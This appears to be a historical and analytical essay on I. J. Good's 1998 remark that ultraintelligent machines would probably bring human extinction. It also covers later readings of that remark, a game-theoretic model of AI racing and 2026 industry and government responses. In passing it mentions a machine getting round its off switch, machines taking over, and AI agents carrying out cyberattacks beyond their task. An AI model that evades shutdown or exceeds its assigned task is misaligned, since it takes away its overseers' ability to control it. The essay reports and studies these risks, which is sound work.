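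Good doesn't say what a takeover would involve. In 1970 he had described a machine that gained power mostly through its advice, and "taking over" could mean that as easily as an armed revolt. He also leaves unclear what people cannot prevent. They might be unable to stop the machines from being built, because each country fears that another will build them first. Or they might build them and then lose control, because a country that checks every decision its machines make would fall behind one that doesn't. Good names no countries and does not explain how competition would have this effect.

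The reference to competition is the newest part of the passage. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, but he had not blamed rivalry between countries for it. In 1962 and 1970 he had hoped that machines would bring rival countries together. By 1998 he thought competition would make the machines impossible to stop.

He also offers no remedy, and he does not say that anyone had tried the safeguards he had suggested since 1959 or that any of them had failed. He says only that people cannot prevent the takeover, which is a bigger change from 1965 than the word "extinction", because the docility condition assumed that people could keep control if the first machine helped them.

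### Lemmings and the deus ex machina

Lemmings are popularly but wrongly believed to throw themselves off cliffs in large groups. By comparing people to lemmings, Good implied that people are bringing the danger on themselves. In 1959 he had thought that whether the outcome was utopia or extermination depended on how the machines handled matters. In 1998 he blamed people, and by writing "we" he included himself.

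The lemming comparison doesn't quite fit the sentence before it. A government that builds a dangerous machine because it fears a rival has a reason, and it may understand the danger perfectly well. The lemmings of the legend run only because the others are running. A warning alone won't stop people who already understand the danger, but it might stop some who are just following others. Good may have believed that both descriptions were true of different people, or he may just have liked the image.

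The closing line about the deus ex machina doesn't commit Good to anything new. He introduces it with "He said also", so he is reporting a remark from 1965. It sounds darker after the lemmings, because a god made in the image of lemmings would be a poor rescuer, but there is a simpler explanation for its presence. The survival sentence opens the 1965 paper and the line about the god ends its second paragraph, so someone summarising the paper from its first page could easily have picked these two lines as the most quotable.

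### What Good said and approved elsewhere

Good does not predict extinction in any other known document from the 1990s or later. How much this matters depends on whether he had an opportunity to mention the prediction.

His best opportunity was the interview Banks recorded with him on 23 December 1993, when Good was 77. Good brought up the 1965 paper himself. After comparing neural networks with programming, he added that brains use both methods, since they work in parallel and also use language and reasoning. He recalled suggesting that artificial nerve cells might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which would save an enormous amount of wiring. He did not mention survival, docility or danger, and Banks did not ask about them.

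The closest he came to discussing whether to stop a technology was a joke about the Pythagoreans. He said they had suppressed their discovery of irrational numbers, which made progress harder for their contemporaries and was one of the earliest bans on new technology. He supposed that they were fundamentalists. The joke is too little evidence to infer a policy on thinking machines, but he doesn't sound preoccupied with the dangers of invention. At the end of the interview, he said he most wanted to work on numerical patterns in the masses of subatomic particles and a theory of legal responsibility.

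Good's silence about extinction in 1993 is a slight reason to think that he changed his mind later. Suppose that, if he already suspected extinction, there was an 80 per cent chance that he would not mention it to an interviewer who didn't ask. His silence is then 1.25 times as probable if he did not suspect it, since in that case he was certain not to mention it. That is about one deciban on Good's own measure of evidence.

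He also had some say in his biography in *Computer Pioneers* (1995), by the historian J. A. N. Lee, which the IEEE Computer Society has put online. Lee prints corrections and comments in square brackets, including at least one in Good's own words, so Good had evidently seen some of the text. Lee praises Good's "remarkable predictions of the future", but his example is the 1962 forecast about computer hardware, and his list of significant publications omits the 1965 paper. To withdraw the survival sentence there, Good would have had to bring it up himself.

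Lee also remarks that one had to "pry" to learn what Good himself had contributed to the wartime work. If Good was as reluctant to discuss his opinions on machines, he could have held the extinction view for years without anyone writing it down.

The award profile on the IEEE Computer Society's website has nothing about ultraintelligent machines. But it is not the biography that Good submitted, or at least not an up-to-date one. Its list of honours stops in November 1990 and it leaves out his retirement in 1994, so someone seems to have compiled it from older material and added the 1998 citation. The profile is therefore not evidence of his opinions at the time of the award.

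Good's curriculum vitae of July 2004 mentions the Computer Pioneer medal but does not comment on machines taking over. Its short list of publications omits the 1965 paper, but the list includes only books, and Good refers readers elsewhere for the rest. He did include some opinions, such as that Tom Flowers, the main engineer of Colossus, deserved a knighthood. He could have added a line about extinction, though a curriculum vitae would be an unusual place for one.

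In the spring of 1992, Virginia Tech planned a series of hour-long recorded interviews with Good and Donald Michie about their wartime and later work, including in artificial intelligence, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. If the recordings exist and Good discussed the future of intelligent machines in them, they would be much better evidence than his silence in documents about other things.

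### The 2005 copy

The word "survival" appeared again under Good's name after 1998. Virginia Tech's repository has a copy of his 1965 paper dated 5 March 2005, and its abstract still begins with the original sentence. A reader could conclude from the date that Good had changed his mind back.

The university's Department of Statistics issued this copy as Technical Report No. 05-3. It has only three pages. The catalogue entry describes it as a reprint from *Advances in Computers* and mentions no revision or new comment, though a cataloguer might have overlooked an added line.

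The abstract is weak evidence of Good's views in 2005, because a reprint normally keeps the original words. The library added the entry to its repository in May 2019, ten years after his death, so he may never have seen the abstract. It isn't known whether he asked the department to issue the reprint. If he did, at 88, he evidently still thought the paper worth reading, but he could have thought so without still believing its first sentence.

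### Why he might have changed his mind

The end of the Cold War is the only explanation with support in the note, and it could account for much of the change. Suppose that in 1965 Good gave people a 10 per cent chance of surviving without the machine and a 40 per cent chance with it. He would have wanted people to build it. If he raised the first figure to 95 per cent after the Cold War and left the second alone, the machine would become the main threat to survival. He could then replace "survival" with "extinction" without having changed his opinion of machines.

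But these figures make sense only if Good thought in 1965 that the machine would probably destroy people, whereas his forecast that year, taken literally, implied that it would probably be docile. If he had put the chance of survival with the machine at 75 per cent, building it after the Cold War would still have been a bad risk, but he would hardly have said that he suspected extinction. So he had probably also lost some confidence that people could control the machine. The end of the Cold War does not explain that loss and, if anything, should have encouraged him, since the fiercest competition between countries had just ended.

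Progress in computing is another possible explanation. Good had worked on chess programming at Oxford, so he probably noticed when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. But he doesn't mention the match or any other advance in the passage, and he had more reason to think the ultraintelligent machine was remote than close. The date he had given for it, 1978, had passed twenty years earlier, and ordinary desktop computers still ran more than twenty times slower than the components he had forecast for that year.

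It is harder to tell whether Good's age influenced his view. He was 81 for nearly all of 1998 (Barrat says 82). He had told Banks that at his age he could not keep up to date and was probably too old for the physics he wanted to do. These remarks are about his own abilities and don't show that age had made him gloomier about the world.

Retirement may have influenced Good's change of mind more than age did. His 1965 claim about survival may have been partly a plea for funds, and by 1998 he no longer needed to raise money. He had brought in more than a million dollars from the National Institutes of Health during his career, but he told Banks that he preferred the freedom of not having a grant. If he had always had doubts about the machine, he now had less reason to play them down. This explanation fits the fears he expressed in 1959 and 1970, but there is no direct evidence that he wrote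 the 1965 sentence with funding in mind.

Good liked to joke in serious documents. In his curriculum vitae he noted that a "President's Invited Paper" had been invited by the president of the American Statistical Association, not by George Bush. He credited some work on a paradox in information theory to himself and "Sir K. Caj Doog", which is Jack Good with each name spelled backwards. Replacing "survival" with "extinction" and then bringing in lemmings fits this style.

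This habit helps explain why he put his view so starkly, but not why he held it. The paradox he investigated with Sir K. Caj Doog was real, and the invited paper was a real honour. Good also tended to label the ideas he didn't want people to take too seriously. He told Banks that his theory about God and coincidences was only "quarter-baked", but he put no such label on his statement that people cannot prevent the machines from taking over.

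## 2009 to 2026: how the note was found and how it has been read

When Good died in April 2009, few people could have known that he had taken back the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He had sent his biography to the IEEE Computer Society eleven years earlier, but nobody had published its passage about extinction.

### The obituaries

*Good is dead*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, listed the obituaries as they came out. The *Telegraph* published one on 10 April, *The Times* on 16 April and the *Guardian* on 29 April. The post complained that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and other major American papers had printed nothing, though the *Los Angeles Times* had run its short notice on 13 April.

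The *Telegraph*'s *Professor Jack Good* has more on thinking machines than the *Guardian*. It traces Good's interest to the later years of the war, when he and Donald Michie "fantasised" about machines that could learn. The obituary mentions the paper on ultraintelligent machines, dating it to 1964, and claims that Clarke quoted it in *2001* to explain how HAL got a mind of its own. Clarke's novel names Good but does not quote him.

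Dan van der Vat, in the *Guardian*, also named the 1965 paper and described HAL as a computer that shows intelligence and emotions but "goes rogue". Neither obituary mentions that Good wanted people to build the machine, that he thought it might be dangerous, or that he later changed his view. The extract from the *Times* obituary on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* page lists artificial intelligence among his "other interests", with chess as the main example.

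The obituarists' silence is weak evidence about what Good believed, because they were writing about a codebreaker and statistician whose main papers on ultraintelligent machines were at least 27 years old. It does make it unlikely that he had spoken publicly about extinction in his last decade, since a famous codebreaker's prediction of human extinction would have been hard to leave out.

### Muehlhauser's timeline

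Luke Muehlhauser posted his timeline on the discussion site LessWrong on 31 March 2012. He wanted to list new ideas about artificial intelligence as a possible catastrophe in the order people had them. Good has three entries, for 1959, 1970 and 1982, and nobody else has more than one. Muehlhauser quoted the sentence about extermination, the story of the machine that gets round its off switch and the suggestion that people might ask an ultraintelligent machine to solve the problems of ethics.

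Some readers wondered why Muehlhauser had bothered. One commenter, Wei Dai, wrote that knowing who first had an idea was little help in deciding what to do now. Muehlhauser answered that his assistants had done most of the work, and that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but he found none.

The timeline stops at 1993, because after that more people took an interest and new ideas came faster. Good's 1998 note would have fallen outside it even if Muehlhauser had known about it. He might have left the note out of a longer version too, since he was collecting new ideas and Good's change of mind about an old one might not have counted.

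More surprisingly, the timeline does not quote the opening sentence of the 1965 paper. Its 1988 entry credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with the idea that people may have to rush towards dangerous machines to survive other dangers. Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that people had very little choice, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive, and a bigger and more competent culture would cope with it better. Good had claimed 23 years earlier that survival depended on building the machine early, though Moravec gave a fuller argument and was franker about the risk.

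Because of this omission, the timeline makes Good look as if he had worried about machines from the start, though he had once called for an ultraintelligent machine.

### Barrat in Blacksburg

Some time after Good's death, James Barrat went to Blacksburg to ask Good's friends how he had come up with the idea of the intelligence explosion. Barrat met Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980, after Good had gone through ten secretaries in thirteen years. She looked after his paperwork until he died, and gave the eulogy at his funeral. She told Barrat that the first time she mailed one of Good's papers to a journal, he supervised how she sealed the envelope and watched her put on the stamp.

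In the yard of Good's old house, Barrat asked her whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion and whether a computer could save the world again. She thought for a moment and said that Good had changed his mind, but that she would have to look through his papers before she could say more. On Barrat's last day in town she remembered the occasion, the 1998 award, and gave him a copy of the biography along with other papers he had asked for. He read the biography in his car before driving home.

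Pendleton remembered a change of mind before she produced the biography, so the idea did not come from Barrat's reading of it. She had worked for Good for 18 years by the time he wrote it, and knew him as well as anyone did. Her testimony would be stronger if she had described a conversation with him, but Barrat reports none. She may have been trying to recall the biography itself, in which case her memory is not separate evidence.

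Barrat also paraphrases her remark. If she really said that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, she was speaking loosely, because in the note he still expects machines to take over. He had changed his opinion of how it would end. Barrat doesn't report asking her when or why Good changed his mind, though she was better placed than anyone to know.

### The "U-turn"

In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat calls the passage Good's "late-in-the-game U-turn". Barrat had grouped Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he writes that the note "turned everything around". He says that he and Good both believed the intelligence explosion "wouldn't end well".

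Barrat had reason to like this version. His book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, and Good, who thought of the intelligence explosion, was an ideal witness for its argument. Barrat also tells the episode as a story, with a half-remembered remark, a wait of some days and a revelation in a car park, and the story works better if Good had been optimistic beforehand.

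The chapter itself contains evidence that Good did not completely reverse his view. Barrat restores the docility condition, which other writers drop, and concludes from it that Good was "acutely aware" in 1965 that the machine could "blow up in our faces". If so, Good's later pessimism was a smaller change than it would have been for an optimist.

Barrat also discusses only the 1962 and 1965 papers, the two most hopeful things Good wrote on the subject. He does not mention the 1959 sentence or the 1970 paper, although Muehlhauser had put both online the year before Barrat's book came out. Like most people, he quotes Good's 1965 sentence about the intelligence explosion without its references, one of which would have led him to the IBM lecture.

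### How far to trust the text

Language Log quotes a rule that Good called Good's law, "what is not checked is wrong". The passage does not yet meet that standard, because nobody has published a comparison of Barrat's transcription with the paper he was given, and no second copy of the passage has turned up in print.

The case for doubt begins with the factual errors in Barrat's chapter. Besides the wrong birth year, the wrong hut and the wrong date for the IBM work, Barrat says that Good was 52 when he moved to Virginia in 1967. The statistician Sandy Zabell, in a scholarly biography of Good, gives his age as 50, which is correct because Good was born in December 1916. Barrat also describes Colossus as the last in a series of machines built to find Enigma settings, but Good and Michie used it on the Lorenz machine, a different German device, as The Telegraph correctly reported.

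Barrat apparently got Good's age in 1967, 52, by subtracting his own wrong birth year, 1915. For 1998 he gives Good's age as 82, which comes from subtracting 1916. He seems to have had two birth years in his notes and never compared them. That is careless, but all the mistakes are in his own account of events, where he was relying on memory, interviews or other books, which is harder than copying six lines from a sheet of paper.

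Barrat's quotations from Good can be checked where the original is available. He quotes Good's 1965 remark about B. V. Bowden with two marked cuts, which remove the details of Bowden's broadcast and a similar remark that Good had heard elsewhere. Neither cut changes the sense. If Barrat treated the note in the same way, whatever he left out was probably unimportant.

Barrat marks only one cut in the note, between the date of the 1965 paper and the word "began", where one would expect the journal's name or the page numbers. He also adds "The paper" and "Good's" in square brackets to make the extract readable on its own. He marks no cut from "Those were his words during the Cold War" to the end, so the sentences about extinction, competition and lemmings follow one another as Good wrote them, unless Barrat cut something without saying so.

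The passage also fits other evidence. Good's curriculum vitae and the IEEE Computer Society both confirm the award and its year. The two lines that Good quotes from himself are in the 1965 paper. One of them, about the deus ex machina, appears nowhere else in Barrat's chapter, and Barrat shows no interest in it, so he is unlikely to have invented it. The passage capitalizes "Man", as the 1965 paper does. It differs from the paper in hyphenating "ultra-intelligent", but the hyphen may be an error in the online text of the chapter, which has many stray hyphens ("al-most", "under-graduate"). Good could also have picked it up from the 1965 page, where the word is split between two lines.

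A larger worry is that the extract lacks its context, because Barrat describes the rest of the biography in one sentence and quotes none of it. If Good went on to write that he hoped he was wrong, or that a treaty might help, readers of *Our Final Invention* would not know. Barrat had no obvious motive for hiding such a line, but he was choosing the part that suited a chapter about danger, and people who choose extracts for effect tend to stop at the strongest point.

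So the wording is probably accurate, and the context is missing.

### Where another copy might be

Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew the biography existed, but somebody at the IEEE Computer Society must have received it in 1998, because Good submitted it.

Parts of what Good prepared for the award have been public for years. The Chessprogramming wiki reproduces some lines from his acceptance speech, which it credits to a page hosted by the Atlas Computer Laboratory, where he worked in the 1960s. In them he recalls two letters he sent to Turing in September and October 1948, with ideas about circuits in the brain and chess-playing machines, and adds that Claude Shannon's paper on chess came out in 1950. He also recalls asking the engineer F. C. Williams in 1951 whether the new computer would show chess positions on its monitoring tubes. He called the question facetious at the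 time, and remarks that it no longer is.

These lines are in the first person ("I mentioned", "I said"), but the passage in Barrat is in the third, so they appear to come from two separate texts, a speech for Good to give and a biography for somebody else to read out. Both looked back on his dealings with Turing, though, so they may overlap, and the speech may have included some of the material that Barrat believed had "probably never" been seen before. An uncut copy of the speech would show whether Good mentioned extinction there too. If he did, someone in the audience may remember it.

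Marc Brodsky also quoted a 1998 speech by Good, presumably the award speech, in a January 2015 post on the blog of Virginia Tech's Special Collections. In the speech, Good said that Turing had "mainly" invented the statistical method used in Hut 8, and called the method the first notable example of sequential analysis, in which people weigh evidence as it arrives and stop when they have enough. Brodsky worked with Good's papers, so he may have found a copy of the speech among them, but he could equally have seen the extracts online.

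Those papers are the obvious place to search. Good compiled the bound volumes himself. The Virginia Tech catalogue gives 36 of them in one place and 41 in another, because the university updated only part of the description after receiving the last five in June 2016. The collection runs from 1925 to 2004, so it covers the year of the award. The catalogue's general description doesn't mention the biography, but a description of 14 boxes would be unlikely to list a document of a page or two. Anyone may consult the papers.

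Two other items could show what Good thought before 1998. One is a videotape in the same collection, *From Codebreaking to Computing*, with interviews of Good and Michie, though its title suggests history more than forecasts. A long interview in the January 1979 issue of the magazine *Omni* looks more promising. Brodsky says it covered precognition, climate control and extraterrestrials before "settling in on" the consequences of intelligent and ultraintelligent machines. It appeared nine years after the paper in which Good described men becoming extinct and three years before the one in which he thought of asking the machine about ethics. Brodsky doesn't report what Good said about the consequences, and quotes the 1965 definition instead.

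### Who repeated it and who left it out

Brodsky's post shows how easily the note gets left out. He did not mention that Good had changed his mind, although he had read at least part of *Our Final Invention*, whose figure for the number of Enigma substitutions he quotes. He also knew of the award and of a speech from the same year, and he printed the paragraph on the intelligence explosion in full, including the docility condition. He was writing for people who had seen *The Imitation Game*, the 2014 film about Turing in which James Northcote plays Good, and he ended by predicting that people would mostly remember Good for his codebreaking.

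The works that can be compared most closely each have a different selection of what Good wrote about the danger.

| Work | 1959: extermination | 1965: survival depends on the machine | 1965: docility condition | 1970: off switch and extinction | 1998: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph and Guardian obituaries (2009) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Muehlhauser (2012) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
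| Barrat (2013) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brodsky (2015) | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Muehlhauser and Barrat published within about a year and a half of each other, and together they covered everything in the table, with no overlap. Muehlhauser's readers saw Good as someone who had been warning about machines since 1959, while Barrat's saw him as an enthusiast who became afraid at 81.

Barrat's book brought the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper back into circulation. A 2017 course page at Roanoke College quotes it and cites the book as its source. The page also quotes the line about the last invention that man need ever make, but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile, a habit Barrat complains about in the chapter the quotation comes from. It does include Barrat's own comment that control "isn't a given".

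A 2021 article about Good's life in a magazine from Virginia Tech, his university, says he wrote articles "warning of" ultraintelligent machines before he worked on *2001*. Only his 1970 paper can fairly be described that way, and it came out two years after the film. Perhaps the writer had heard about the 1998 note and assumed that Good had always thought the machines were dangerous, or perhaps HAL affected how people remember everyone who advised on the film.

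Others still saw Good as a supporter of building ultraintelligent machines. In 2022 the British chip company Graphcore was planning a computer named after him, for programs with as many as 500 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The company meant it as a first step towards his ultraintelligent machine. This was faithful to what Good wrote in 1965, but it was an odd tribute because, in his last known comment on such machines, he said he suspected they would mean extinction.

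Writers who repeat the note tend to state it more strongly than Good did. In Barrat's text, Good suspects that "survival" in an old sentence "should be replaced" by "extinction". A short biography that has circulated online says he suspected that the machine would lead to the extinction of man, and cites Pendleton as the authority. The paraphrase is reasonable, since the revised sentence makes little sense if read literally. But it leaves out international competition, the only reason Good gave for thinking that people could not prevent a takeover. It also gives the impression that Good told Pendleton this himself, when she supplied a document.

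### Reversal, joke or old doubt

The plain sense of the note supports Barrat's reading that Good reversed himself, since Good quoted his own sentence and replaced "survival" with "extinction". Pendleton also spoke of a change of mind, and anyone who knows only the 1965 paper would agree with them. But Good's texts of 1959 and 1970, which Barrat did not use, complicate this reading. If Good did reverse himself, he reversed only the position of the 1965 paper, and he had already moved partly away from it in 1970.

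Good might also have been joking, as he often did in serious documents. Van der Vat mentions a 1988 paper in which Good surveyed the literature on a topic and mostly reviewed his own contributions, on the grounds that "I have read them all carefully". Good's papers include a group labelled "PBIs", for partly baked ideas. The mention of lemmings in an award biography also seems meant to amuse.

Pendleton's testimony is the best evidence that Good was not joking. She had put up with his humour for years, and she remembered that he had changed his mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that she would have remembered it that way 80 per cent of the time if he was serious and 20 per cent of the time if he was joking. Her testimony then multiplies the odds that he was serious by four, or about six decibans, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 80 per cent. Good could also make a serious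 point in a funny way, as he did with "Ludditeniks" in 1970.

The remaining possibility is that in 1998 Good returned to a fear he had held since 1959. This fits the documents better than a reversal does. An old fear would explain why he wrote "extinction" so briefly, without describing any shock that had changed his mind.

But nothing in the passage suggests that he saw it as a return. The dates in his award speech suggest that Good cared a lot about having been first, so he might have been expected to mention that he had raised human extinction in print 39 years before. He doesn't in the passage Barrat prints. He may have done so elsewhere in the biography, or thought one sentence at the end of an IBM lecture too minor to claim. He may also have forgotten it, since by his own count he had published more than two thousand shorter pieces, and the sentence he remembered in 1998 was the one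 that people quoted.

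## 1998 to 2026: does international competition make a machine takeover unavoidable?

In the 1998 note Good's only reason for thinking that people could not prevent the machines from taking over was international competition. Set out in steps, the argument probably goes like this:

1. Several countries can build an ultraintelligent machine, and each fears what will happen if a rival has one first.
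2. So no country stops, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.
3. The winner therefore finishes the machine before anyone knows how to control it.
4. The machine takes over.

To conclude that a takeover would lead to extinction, Good also needed the premise that machines in control would kill people or let them die out. A machine could instead take over and look after people, as in the utopia he had imagined in 1959. Intelligence would not guarantee this, since a machine could understand ethics and still not act on it. Good did not defend the premise in the passage that Barrat prints.

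The argument that competition makes a takeover unavoidable is weakest in the step from racing to losing control. Airlines compete hard, yet their planes seldom crash. Whether countries in a race would build an unsafe machine depends on how much safety they would give up for speed.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically. It cites Good's 1965 paper for the idea that the first true artificial intelligences would be extremely powerful, but it does not cite his 1998 note, which Barrat published in 2013.

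In the model, several teams race to build the first such machine. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's machine succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.9 has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

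The effect of cutting corners depends on µ, the largest possible difference in capability between teams. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 10, that gain is small next to the possible difference in capability. If µ is 0.5, it can outweigh any difference.

Teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

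Suppose two teams compete, µ is 1, enmity is 1 and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Its prospects are then worth 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.536, so it gains by being less safe. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep lowering their safety until it reaches 0.5.

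At that level, neither team gains by changing its level alone. Each team's prospects are worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If one team moved down to 0.4, its prospects would fall to 0.238, and if it moved up to 0.6, they would fall to 0.243. The probability of disaster is 50 per cent, and both teams have halved their prospects by competing.

Now suppose enmity is 0.5, so a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own. With full safety on both sides, each team's expected value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 gets 0.595 × 0.9 + 0.405 × 0.5, or about 0.738. Neither team gains by lowering its safety any more, so both stay at full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

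When the teams don't know anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. The race is dangerous only if that product exceeds µ.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

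Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. That would give the other team nearly a 30 per cent chance of success, whereas the leader's success is worth nothing to it. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to remove this incentive. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 42 per cent, whereas teams that knew nothing about any team's capability would run no risk.

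### What the model does to Good's argument

The model supports Good's view that sensible competitors can bring about a result that none of them wants, but it does not show that a machine takeover is unavoidable. Even when each side thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, half of the two-team races in the example end without disaster. Disaster becomes certain only as µ approaches zero, when winning depends almost entirely on recklessness rather than skill. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for real countries, so the percentages are only illustrative.

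The model also assumes that a team can make its machine completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Good was not sure of this in 1965, as his docility condition shows. If nobody can ever learn to control such a machine, building one would lead to a takeover even in a country with no rivals.

The race also depends on how bad people expect the disaster to be. Suppose a country values its own success at 100, a rival's at 60 and human extinction at 0. Losing to the rival is then 40 points worse than winning and extinction is 100 points worse, so the country's enmity is 40/100, or 0.4. Two such countries with µ at 1 would take full precautions. If their leaders instead expect a takeover to leave people alive, in a condition worth 30, a disaster is only 70 points worse than winning. Enmity rises to 40/70, or about 0.57, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 12.5 per cent. Leaders who shared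 Good's suspicion of extinction would therefore have more reason to slow down than leaders who expected only a takeover, so a takeover would be easier to prevent if governments believed his warning.

Philosophers have disputed the idea that no country would stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that people overestimate the prize, underestimate the risks and forget that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If this is right, racing is not even in a country's own interest. Good's argument could still hold, because it requires only that countries believe they must race.

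Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of losing has this effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a study in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk that reached at most 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came partly from the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and not only from a taste for risk. But each player's risk was private, whereas an uncontrolled ultraintelligent machine would endanger the loser as well, which gives both sides a reason for restraint that the players lacked.

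*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities, which seems to contradict the 2013 model's finding that such knowledge is dangerous. The likely explanation is that teams in the 2013 model choose their safety only once, whereas firms that can watch each other over time can slow down together and speed up again if one of them cheats.

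### Companies: a dropped pledge and a delay

As far as the public knows, nobody has built a machine that meets Good's definition. Events since 1998 can therefore show whether rivals are willing to stop, but not whether an ultraintelligent machine would take over if they continued.

The clearest evidence for Good's view comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic cited "a collective action problem" when it dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the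 pace".

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match their precautions, delaying if necessary. It makes no promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals. Its policy is much like that of the leader in the racing model, whose safety depends on its lead.

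Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles Good's, but the company was acting on a forecast: it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an advocate of the change noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

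On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make the risks worse, and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, much as Good had predicted. And in an incident involving the company Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Amodei wanted outside evaluators with the access of an employee, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He hoped that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment, or getting machines to pursue the aims people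 intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's evaluators would check whether a company was keeping to its precautions, which could let rivals trust an agreement to slow down. The 2013 model leaves out knowledge of whether rivals are taking precautions. Its teams learn how capable the others are, which tempts them to cut corners.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, said his company had been discussing the subject in recent weeks and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs another rival, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities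 from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, because a company could still use a withheld model to design its successor.

Anthropic chose on its own to postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), no accident had prompted the delay, the company might extend it, and smaller-scale research was continuing. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when it had an obvious reason to impress investors with speed. Either it thought its lead was large enough or it accepted a delay that its February policy did not require. Both possibilities suggest that commercial competition leaves some room for caution, at least for six weeks. For Good to be wrong, competitors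 would have to hold back until they learned to control such machines.

Amodei did not think such gestures were enough. In his November essay he asked Congress for compulsory audits and for power to block dangerous models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. If Sacks is right about the motive, the companies' enthusiasm for slowing down is weaker evidence against Good's view than it looks.

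### Governments: a refusal and a dialogue

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Good's argument depends on this fear of losing. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

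China also objected to Amodei's plan. He wanted tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Even so, the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements; the White House uses the term "Super Intelligence" and Beijing uses "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, so the term does not mean that the talks are about the ultraintelligent machines Good described.

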